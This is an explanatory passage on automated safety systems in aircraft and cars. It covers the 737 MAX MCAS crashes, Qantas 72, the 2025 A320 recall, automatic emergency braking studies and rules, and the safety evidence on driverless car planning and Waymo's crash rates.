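| Later commands | Several, until the crew disconnected the motor | More than 20 | One before the crew disconnected the motor, one after its apparent reconnection |
| Outcome | Landed at Jakarta | Crashed, 189 killed | Crashed, 157 killed |

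On all three flights, the captain's stick shaker started around liftoff, and MCAS activated once the crew retracted the flaps. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but on the 737 MAX it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

The first crew countered several nose-down commands before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain disconnected the trim motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it again. This test showed that the motor was carrying out the unwanted commands, and it did not require him to know that MCAS existed. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

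They also had help from a third pilot. Swaragita (2019) reported in *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* that KNKT, the Indonesian investigation agency, had confirmed that another qualified 737 MAX pilot was in the cockpit. A third person who isn't flying or running checklists has more attention to spare for a moving trim wheel.

The next crew did not benefit from the discovery. According to FlightGlobal, the captain reported three faults in the maintenance log but did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway stabiliser or the cutout switches, and the crew returned the switches to normal after landing. Leaving them set to cutout would have given mechanics a strong clue.

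The crew of Lion Air 610 first countered each command with the trim switches, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This disabled MCAS, though they could not have known why the commands had stopped. The Independent quotes KNKT's finding that the manuals and training did not mention MCAS. When the crew retracted the flaps, the commands resumed and came more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

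This crew had minutes to respond and many opportunities to use the cutout switches. But each correction seemed to work for a few seconds, which made the fault look less like the continuous runaway described in the procedure.

After the first crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive telling crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure, so the Ethiopian crew had more information. They disconnected the motor roughly half a minute after the first command. By then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. With the motor disconnected, they could correct the trim only by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force at high speed, and the engines were still at takeoff power. The first officer tried the wheel and said it wasn't working.

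The flight lasted about six minutes. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The FAA had concluded from the October 28 flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could identify the fault and correct it with existing procedures. One success was weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly because the flight had an extra pilot. Across all three flights, crews could sometimes correct the fault, but none did so as quickly as Boeing had assumed.

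### What the investigators disagree about

KNKT criticised MCAS's reliance on one sensor, the missing information about the system, the maintenance that had put a badly calibrated sensor on the aircraft, and the crew. According to Aviation Safety Network's summary, KNKT found that weaknesses in handling, checklist use and communication had already appeared in training.

The Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause of the second crash, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB objected that their report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. It took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself because, it said, the Ethiopian agency had left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022). AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) reports that France's investigation agency made the same complaint.

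They also disagreed about why the sensor failed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Announces Detailed Criticism Of Ethiopia's Max 8 Accident Findings* (2023). The Ethiopians blamed an electrical defect dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB thought something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor's vane and broken it off.

Ethiopia's government owns the airline and Boeing is American, so both countries had a stake in the findings. The French agency had less reason to protect Boeing, so its agreement with the NTSB is more persuasive. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater role than the design.

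The crew could probably have done better by reducing power early and trimming fully before disconnecting the motor. But the NTSB itself had found in 2019 that certification relied on pilots responding in ways that these crews did not. An investigator can fault the crew and still conclude that the design was unsafe, because if a system needs a fast and correct diagnosis from every crew, some crew will eventually fail to make one.

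### How Boeing changed MCAS

The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from the two sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. On each of the three flights, the readings differed by far more than that.

Requiring two sensors to agree within 5.5 degrees makes false activation much less likely. Suppose a sensor reads falsely high on one flight in a million. The original design, which relied on one sensor, would activate falsely about once in a million flights. If the two sensors fail independently, both will read falsely high on the same flight only about once in a trillion flights, and their readings would still have to agree. The real rate of false activation is probably higher because some causes affect both sensors, such as a repair shop that calibrates both wrongly in the same way.

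When the sensors agree, the program uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. If the previous result was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 3 and 8, it uses 3, so one erratic sensor has little effect. If both sensors rise, to 8 and 9, it uses 8.

With the stricter threshold, MCAS will more often fail to activate when it is needed. A pilot who approaches a stall after MCAS has switched off will feel a lighter column than the rules normally require. The stricter threshold is still worthwhile, because this situation is rare and the pilot still has a stall warning. Auto GCAS likewise does nothing when its data is unreliable.

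Boeing also limited what MCAS can do if it activates on false data. It now gives only one command for each high angle-of-attack event, and the pilot's use of the trim switch no longer resets it. It also stops before the crew would be unable to hold the aircraft level with the column alone. Pilots could interrupt the original MCAS, but it acted again five seconds after each interruption. A pilot can now keep control by pulling back on the column, without first identifying the fault. The FAA required that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

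MCAS still relies on a single sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other. A second, undetected fault could then activate MCAS falsely, but it would issue only one command of up to 2.5 degrees.

### Qantas 72: three sensors and a flawed filter

Adding sensors does not help if the program combines their readings badly. On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The other two worked normally throughout.

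The Australian investigators' report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), describes how the flight control computers normally processed the angle of attack. They compared all three values and used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly departed from the others, the computers used a remembered value instead for 1.2 seconds. This filter removed isolated spikes very effectively, but a second spike could get through if it arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the remembered value expired.

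For example, if the true angle was 2 degrees and the spike read 50, the average of the two would be 26 degrees, which would indicate a deep stall. The middle of the three values would be 2 degrees.

The computers pushed the nose down for less than two seconds. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down, lost 650 feet and threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously. The autopilot had disconnected two minutes before the first dive, and the crew were working through a stream of mostly false warnings. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate, but no pilot could have diagnosed the fault within the two seconds that the first nose-down command lasted.

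The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. They considered a worse outcome very unlikely, so the failure was within the rate that certification allows for its severity. Airbus still redesigned the filter. The designers had reviewed, simulated and tested the original without finding the weakness, because nobody had considered frequent spikes from a single unit.

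### The A320 recall of 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the agency's records. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the pitch after four or five seconds. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* says the aircraft probably began to pitch down as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer to another. These computers turn commands from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces.

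Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A fast particle that strikes a memory chip can change a stored 0 to a 1. In *Single Event Upset*, SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre, considers this the most likely trigger. The NTSB was more cautious and described the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor while its investigation continued.

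Particles strike aircraft computers all the time, and designers add protection against the errors they cause. In this case, EASA says a software update introduced the weakness. The recall covered some 6,000 aircraft, more than half the A320 family's global fleet, according to Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). Airlines had to correct each aircraft before its next passenger flight. For many aircraft, the repair took a few hours at most. It essentially reversed the update, ch-aviation (2025) reported.

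The recall followed a drop of only 100 feet, but the worst case in EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) is an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. Going back to the older software was a minor disruption by comparison, so weak evidence about the cause was enough to justify a recall on that scale.

### Bad data, bad logic and corrupted computation

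The three faults needed different remedies. On the 737 MAX, the angle sensor was wrong and the program responded as Boeing had designed it to. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the error. On Qantas 72, the computers already had two correct readings and compared sensors, but the filter had a gap, so the remedy was better logic. On the A320, the computer could have issued a wrong command despite correct sensors and a sound control rule if it corrupted a value while processing it. More angle sensors would not prevent that, but error-correcting memory or a second computer that repeats the calculation might.

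An accident can involve both bad data and bad logic. The false values on Qantas 72 probably arose when the air data unit labelled the value of one measurement as another, so a computing error in one machine became bad data for the next. MCAS also had bad logic, because its designers let data from a single sensor trigger repeated nose-down movements.

Boeing's redesign also addresses a computer fault that Boeing and the FAA found while reviewing MCAS. The fault was extremely unlikely, but it could have moved the stabiliser and required a quick response from the crew. Each of the two flight control computers now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation and shuts off those commands if the two differ for a total of one second.

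### Accidents that automatic protection prevents

Defenders of automatic flight controls reply that these systems have also saved aircraft. Most modern Airbus airliners have flight-envelope protection, which limits how far a pilot can pitch, bank or slow the aircraft. If a pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers hold the wing just short of a stall. MCAS instead changed the feel of the column, and a pilot could still stall the aircraft.

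The best-known example of stall protection helping a pilot is the A320 that lost both engines to birds and landed on the Hudson River in January 2009. All 155 people aboard survived. The NTSB found that the protection let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, although the computers reduced the effect of his final attempt to raise the nose. He might have avoided a stall without the protection, but he had only seconds left and was flying slower than he intended.

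Five months later, an Air France A330 lost its stall protection over the Atlantic. Ice blocked its speed probes, the readings disagreed, and the computers disconnected the autopilot and turned off the protection. One of the pilots held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. With good data, the protection would probably have prevented that stall. The accident is evidence that the protection is valuable, but it also shows the risk of switching functions off when sensors disagree. Doing so is safe only if the crew can fly without the function, and losing the feel that MCAS adds is much less serious than losing stall protection in cloud at night.

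Airbus's accident statistics show fewer fatal losses of control per flight among airliners with envelope protection than among the previous generation. Airbus stands to benefit from that comparison, and newer aircraft also have better displays, more reliable engines and often different operators. The figures are consistent with the claim that protection saves lives, but they cannot show how much of the improvement it caused.

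Counting prevented accidents directly is harder because they don't appear in accident records. Airlines could use recorded flight data to count how often pilots pull hard enough to reach the limit, but many of those pilots would have eased off anyway, and some may pull harder because they know the protection is there. Unlike in the F-16 cases with an unconscious pilot, engineers would have to estimate what a conscious pilot would have done next. They could get a rough estimate by replaying recorded events in a simulator with the protection switched off.

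Qantas 72 injured 119 people and killed nobody, and it was the only dive of its kind in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. If envelope protection prevented even one fatal stall in that time, it did more good than the flawed filter did harm. MCAS provided a much smaller benefit, a heavier column in conditions that airline pilots seldom reach, and it contributed to 346 deaths.

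## Automatic emergency braking in cars

Nearly every new car sold in the United States has automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver has not done enough to prevent it. Like MCAS, it acts without human approval and sometimes responds to false information. But unnecessary braking usually just slows the car, so designers can accept more false alarms than they could in an aircraft. Rear-end crashes are also common enough for researchers to measure the system's effect on real roads.

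### From detection to braking

The system uses a radar, a camera or both to detect what is ahead, and calculates the time to collision as TCAS does. When that time becomes short, it warns the driver. If the driver then brakes too gently, the system adds braking force, and if the driver does nothing, it brakes by itself.

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph (18 m/s) when a stopped car comes into view 36 metres ahead, two seconds away. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 m/s every second, so stopping takes 18² / (2 × 8), or about 20 metres. The car must start braking within about 0.9 seconds to avoid a crash. The delays below are typical values, not measurements from a particular car.

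| Who brakes | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, at once | 0.3 s | Stops 10 m short |
| Alert driver | 1.0 s | Hits at 13 mph |
| Computer, after giving the driver one second to respond | 1.3 s | Hits at 25 mph |
| Surprised driver | 1.5 s | Hits at 30 mph |
| Driver looking at a phone | 2 s or more | Hits at 40 mph |

A surprised driver reacts half a second later than an alert one, and that delay multiplies the energy of the impact by five. An automatic braking system loses most of its advantage if it waits for the driver to react first.

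Auto GCAS avoids needless recoveries by waiting until almost no pilot could still pull up. A car's computer can do the same only at low speed, because a driver can also swerve. Moving two metres sideways takes roughly 0.9 seconds at any speed, but the time needed for braking grows with speed:

| Speed | Latest time to brake | Latest time to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.7 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
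| 40 mph | 1.1 s | 0.9 s |
| 62 mph | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

To prevent a crash at 25 mph, the computer can wait to brake until it is too late for the driver to swerve. At 62 mph, it must brake while an attentive driver may still be about to change lanes. Preventing high-speed crashes completely therefore means braking on weaker evidence that a crash is coming.

### The PARTS study

The best field evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million had been in a crash.

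Police reports do not record how far each car had driven, so the researchers could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead, they compared crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead, which the system should help to prevent, with crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which they assumed the system does not affect.

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
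| With automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The first ratio is 58% lower than the second. Adjusting for the driver's age, the weather, the age of the car's design and other differences brought the reduction to 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%.

That narrow interval reflects only random error. A careful driver hits fewer cars but probably gets hit from behind about as often as anyone else, so if careful people tended to buy equipped cars, the effect of their caution would look like an effect of the system. The adjustments only partly correct for this. The newest models also included hardly any unequipped cars for comparison, so the researchers had to assume that an earlier trend in crash rates had continued. The carmakers had an interest in a good result too, although the non-profit MITRE did the analysis. Even so, these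 problems would have to be very large to account for a reduction of a half.

The system prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in the dark, in bad weather, on curves and at intersections. It was also less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. The study found no statistically significant benefit for the heaviest pickup trucks.

A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found 55% fewer rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 42% fewer with serious or fatal ones. The effect was smaller for the worst crashes, possibly because they happen at higher speeds.

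The results for pedestrians and cyclists were much weaker. Cars that could brake for them had 9% fewer crashes with them, with an interval of 3% to 14%. The raw counts show a difference of about 26%. The adjustments removed most of that difference, so somewhat different adjustments could change the result considerably. For serious and fatal injuries, the reduction was 10%, with an interval of 1.5% to 17.8%. A pedestrian can step into the road less than a second before impact, when even instant braking can't stop the car in time.

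PARTS did not find that darkness changed the system's effect on pedestrian crashes, but the equipped cars had only about 4,200 of these crashes, enough to detect only a large difference. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated that such systems cut pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall, but she found no evidence that they helped on unlit roads at night.

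### Braking without cause

A steel plate in the road can reflect radar much as a stopped car does, and a parked car on a bend can appear to be straight ahead. If designers lower the threshold for braking so that the system misses fewer real obstacles, it will also brake more often for objects like these.

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints that the cars had braked with nothing in the way. Six alleged a collision with minor injuries. By 2024 the investigation covered about 3 million Hondas, according to a headline linked in the Automotive News article *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024). In late 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a software update could cause false collision warnings or sudden braking. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

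Driver complaints are a poor measure of how often automatic emergency braking activates when there is no hazard. Most drivers who are briefly frightened probably never report it, and some who do may not have noticed a real hazard.

When a car brakes falsely, the danger to following traffic depends mainly on how much speed the car loses. If the driver behind brakes in the same way after a delay, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. Suppose two cars are travelling at 67 mph (30 m/s), 30 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes falsely for one second and loses 6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 9 metres, leaving 21 metres between the cars. If it brakes to a stop, the driver behind needs a gap of 45 metres but has only 30, so the cars collide.

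This shifts risk from people in front of the car to its own occupants and to those behind, who did not choose the system. The PARTS study cannot measure this shift because its method assumes that automatic braking does not change how often a car gets hit from behind. If the system did cause more of these crashes, the study would overstate its benefit. With a 5% increase, for example, the true reduction in crashes with the vehicle ahead would be about 46% instead of 49%. The system would still prevent far more crashes than it caused, since for every 100 crashes of each kind without it, there would be about 46 fewer crashes with the vehicle ahead and five more from behind.

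### The US rule for new cars

Carmakers first installed these systems widely under a voluntary commitment from 2016. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), all 20 participating companies have met it. The standard was low. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

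In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a much stricter standard, FMVSS 127, for cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, list its main requirements:

- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph.
- It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph for an imminent collision with a vehicle, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.
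- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.

NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The 360 lives are just under 1% of annual US road deaths, a small share partly because most new cars already had some form of automatic emergency braking.

The rule also includes two tests for false braking, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Adopts Rule Requiring Automatic Emergency Braking on Light Vehicles* (2024). In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadwork trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds more than 0.25 g of braking.

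These tests can identify a system that reliably brakes for a steel plate, but they cannot measure how often false braking happens in ordinary driving. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year. If one false braking event in 1,000 injured somebody (an invented figure), one added event every 125,000 miles, or about every nine years for an average driver, would cause as many injuries as the rule prevents. With any plausible figure, detecting a harmful rate would take an enormous amount of driving.

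Carmakers and the parts supplier Bosch objected that the test speeds were too high and that meeting them would cause more false braking, Automotive News reported. The head of their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the rule "disastrous" and said it would make cars more expensive without really improving safety. Carmakers have a financial interest in avoiding better sensors, but their warning about false braking is consistent with the physics, since a car must start braking earlier to avoid a crash at 62 mph. Better sensors could reduce both misses and false alarms, as a better model did for ACAS X. The dispute is largely about whether carmakers can achieve this by the deadline and how much it would cost.

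NHTSA left the rule largely unchanged after a review in November 2024, and the alliance challenged it in court in January 2025. The court has kept the case on hold since that February while the government reconsiders the rule.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking rule, adopted two and a half years earlier, from September 2029 to September 2031. It announced the proposal in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The 2029 deadline remains in force until the agency adopts the change. NHTSA said that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

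*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter vehicle standards, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". By NHTSA's own estimate, two years' worth of new cars without the stricter systems could mean about 720 more deaths over those cars' lifetimes. The real number would be lower if many carmakers met the standard early, or if systems rushed out for 2029 would have braked more often when there was no hazard.

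### Drivers with and without the system

The PARTS study compared drivers who had automatic braking with drivers who did not, and drivers in both groups avoided most crashes without help. Every car with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so some of the benefit probably came from drivers who heard the warning and braked themselves. The researchers did not know whether the system was switched on or had braked in any given crash.

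A system can therefore halve crashes and still be much worse than a person at braking in time. Suppose that in 1,000 situations a car will hit the one ahead unless the driver or the system brakes. Drivers alone brake in time in 990 of them and crash in ten. The system alone would brake in time in 950, including five of the ten that drivers miss. Together they crash five times, half as often as drivers alone. Without the driver, the system would crash 50 times, five times as often as drivers alone. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, because no one sends ordinary cars onto public roads with only the emergency brake to stop them. Driverless cars use far more capable systems.

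Drivers and automatic braking work well together because they tend to fail in different situations. A driver looking at a phone can miss a stopped car in broad daylight that radar and a camera would easily detect. Darkness and heavy rain impair both the driver's vision and the camera, so the system is more likely to miss the same obstacles as the driver. That may be one reason PARTS found a smaller benefit in those conditions.

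## Driverless cars in the seconds around a crash

A driverless car has no attentive driver to catch what the system misses. But unlike automatic emergency braking, the system also controls the car before danger appears, including how fast it passes a row of parked cars. A comparison with a human driver can therefore cover the whole drive or only the last second or two, and the results may differ.

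### How a car chooses a path

Many driverless cars repeat the same cycle several times a second. The computer predicts where everyone nearby may go, generates many possible paths for the car, scores each one and follows the path with the best score. Companies generally keep their scoring formulas secret, but *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents one in full, along with the code.

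One program uses a neural network to predict each road user's most likely path and how far the person might stray from it. Suppose the car will drive through a strip of road 2 metres wide, and a pedestrian will most likely be 2 metres from the nearest edge of that strip. The chance that the pedestrian will be in the strip is about 2% if the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and about 14% if the standard deviation is 2 metres. The car should therefore slow down or keep farther away when the prediction is less certain, even if the pedestrian's most likely path is the same.

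The program then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted this scale to US crash records, using the masses and speeds of those involved and the angle and place of impact. They deliberately left out age and gender. Mass matters a great deal. When a 2,000 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 96% of the car's speed, and the car's own by about 4%.

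The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm. A simplified cost formula adds these risks together:

cost = (a × passenger's risk) + (b × pedestrian's risk) + (c × other driver's risk) + penalty for breaking traffic rules + penalty for delay

The weights a, b and c set how much each person's risk counts. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and the car can brake in its lane, brake while crossing the centre line towards an oncoming car, or brake while scraping along a row of parked cars. The table gives made-up risks, multiplied by 1,000 to make them easier to read:

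| Path | Passenger | Pedestrian | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 1 | 40 | 0 | 41 |
| Cross the centre line | 12 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Scrape the parked cars | 25 | 10 | 0 | 35 |

Leaving out the two penalties, the cheapest path depends on the weights:

| Weights | Brake in lane | Cross the centre line | Scrape the parked cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 41 | 32 (chosen) | 35 |
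| Passenger counts triple | 43 (chosen) | 56 | 85 |
| Oncoming driver counts double | 41 | 44 | 35 (chosen) |
| Pedestrian counts half | 21 (chosen) | 28 | 30 |

Giving the passenger three times as much weight as each of the others, rather than equal weight, lowers the passenger's risk by 11 and the oncoming driver's by 12, but raises the pedestrian's by 32. A traffic rule can also shift risk. With equal weights and a penalty of 5 for crossing the centre line, the car would scrape the parked cars instead, which more than doubles the passenger's risk.

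The risk estimates matter as much as the weights. If the true chance of hitting the oncoming car is twice what the driverless car estimated, the true total for crossing the centre line is 56 instead of 32, and the path it chose as the safest is the most dangerous of the three.

The formula that Geisslinger and colleagues use combines the average risk, the differences in risk between people, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer, with no separate weight for each person. It also gives less weight, though never zero, to the risk faced by people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Each part has drawbacks. Equalising risk favours the centre line in the example, because that position spreads the danger almost evenly, including to an oncoming driver who had nothing to do with it. Discounting for responsibility treats a careless adult and a frightened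 child alike unless the car can tell them apart.

The program first rejects any path whose risk exceeds a fixed maximum, so it may wait behind a cyclist instead of overtaking. It then compares the remaining paths on risk, comfort and delay. If every path exceeds the maximum, it compares them on risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which considered only the risk to the car, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes. Among the 100 highest risks, their planner greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, with a smaller increase in the risk to the car. The benefit to pedestrians and cyclists was much less clear in the total harm from simulated crashes, perhaps because there were few crashes. The simulated road users never reacted to the car, and the team did not test the discount for responsibility.

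*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) makes a related criticism of planners that measure risk only from the car's point of view. Lowering that risk does not necessarily lower everyone else's, so the paper's planner can switch between the perspectives of different road users.

Outsiders can inspect weights that are written down, as they can inspect the penalties in ACAS X. A system that learns to drive from examples may have no written weights, though its behaviour still favours some people over others.

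### Do trolley problems matter?

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers have asked people around the world similar questions about cars with failed brakes, such as whether to spare a child or an old person.

Many engineers object that real emergencies rarely resemble these dilemmas. A car cannot reliably predict who will die on each path, and its sensors usually detect little about the people in front of it. Braking hard in the lane is often best for everyone. When no safe path is left, the car's speed a few seconds earlier usually matters more than its final choice of path. An expert group advising the European Commission therefore treated dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management.

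These dilemmas are rare, as the objection says, but cars still have to trade one person's safety against another's in ordinary manoeuvres that wouldn't look like dilemmas to an observer. Suppose a fleet passes 10 million cyclists a year, and passing half a metre closer raises the chance of a collision on each pass by one in a million. Passing closer would save the passengers a little time and injure perhaps ten more cyclists a year.

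The people who bear the risk may also have no say in the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that passengers prefer cars that protect them whatever the harm to others, which gives manufacturers a reason to build such cars. They want society to agree on the weights, but also suggest letting users choose. Those two aims conflict if a passenger can buy extra protection that increases the risk to pedestrians who never agreed to it.

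### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has compared its cars with human drivers by simulating the cars in reconstructions of real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period around Chandler, Arizona. They simulated Waymo's system in place of the driver who started each crash and, separately, the driver who had to respond.

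Waymo (2021) examined how its system would have handled 72 crashes. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. This benefit is not evidence of quick reactions, because a car that stops at red lights and keeps to the speed limit never creates many of these emergencies. In place of the responding driver, the system avoided 82% of crashes and reduced the severity of the rest, except when another vehicle hit it from behind.

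Comparing the system with the original drivers is unfair to people because the sample, like other accident records, leaves out drivers who avoided a crash. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used a better standard, a simulated driver that Waymo calls NIEON. This driver is sober and always has "eyes on the conflict", which makes it more consistent than any real person.

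The study covered 16 cases in which the Waymo car had to respond to someone else's sudden mistake:

| | Waymo | Attentive driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The difference of two crashes could easily be due to the choice of cases. The difference in injury risk is more persuasive, because less than half as much risk remained with Waymo's system as with the model, and the system did better in every case. But the model itself prevented ten of these fatal crashes, so steady attention alone would have achieved much of what the system did.

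The result also depends on how quickly the model reacts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo fitted the model's response times to drivers who were watching the road, with longer times for dangers that develop gradually. Waymo can make the test stricter or easier by changing those times. Waymo's employees built the model, ran the simulations and designed the system being tested, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study.

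### Crash rates on real roads

Simulations can include only the crashes that researchers think of, whereas crash rates include everything. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
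| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The counts include every crash in these categories that involved contact with a moving or temporarily stopped Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

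Police never hear about some crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for crashes with any injury, assuming that 32% of them go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The other two benchmarks are uncorrected, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

The figure for serious injuries rests on only about three Waymo crashes, where the human benchmark predicts about 58. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, and errors in the benchmark could widen that range. The benchmark for crashes with any injury, for example, is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates are much closer together, at 0.67 and 0.86, so the difference between its apparent improvement in San Francisco (90%) and Los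 Angeles (65%) comes mostly from the human benchmarks.

The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for predicting what would happen if Waymo replaced typical traffic, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo should expect a smaller gain. Even if careful drivers had half as many serious crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be about 90% lower than theirs.

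The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, at about half (88 compared with 169). These include crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle in front and crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo's system can do little to prevent the second kind, although unexpected braking may cause some of them.

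### Who produced the evidence

Waymo employees wrote most of the studies behind these figures, although several have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The results have been fairly stable. At 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found an 80% reduction in crashes with a reported injury, close to the current 82%.

A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, used insurance claims rather than relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the study's finding that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Swiss Re has its own data and a financial interest in pricing risk correctly,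 but the study is not independent of Waymo.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses the reports that US regulators require from all operators to compare the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have. This comparison doesn't require mileage figures from any company. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding collisions at intersections, those collisions should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes, and the results fit that pattern. But the shares don't show how often the cars crash, because they would stay the same if a company had twice as many crashes of every kind.

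Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can check its calculations, but they still rely on the company to measure its miles and report its crashes. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong, but no independent study of comparable size has confirmed the exact reduction.

### Whether the mileage is enough to compare deaths

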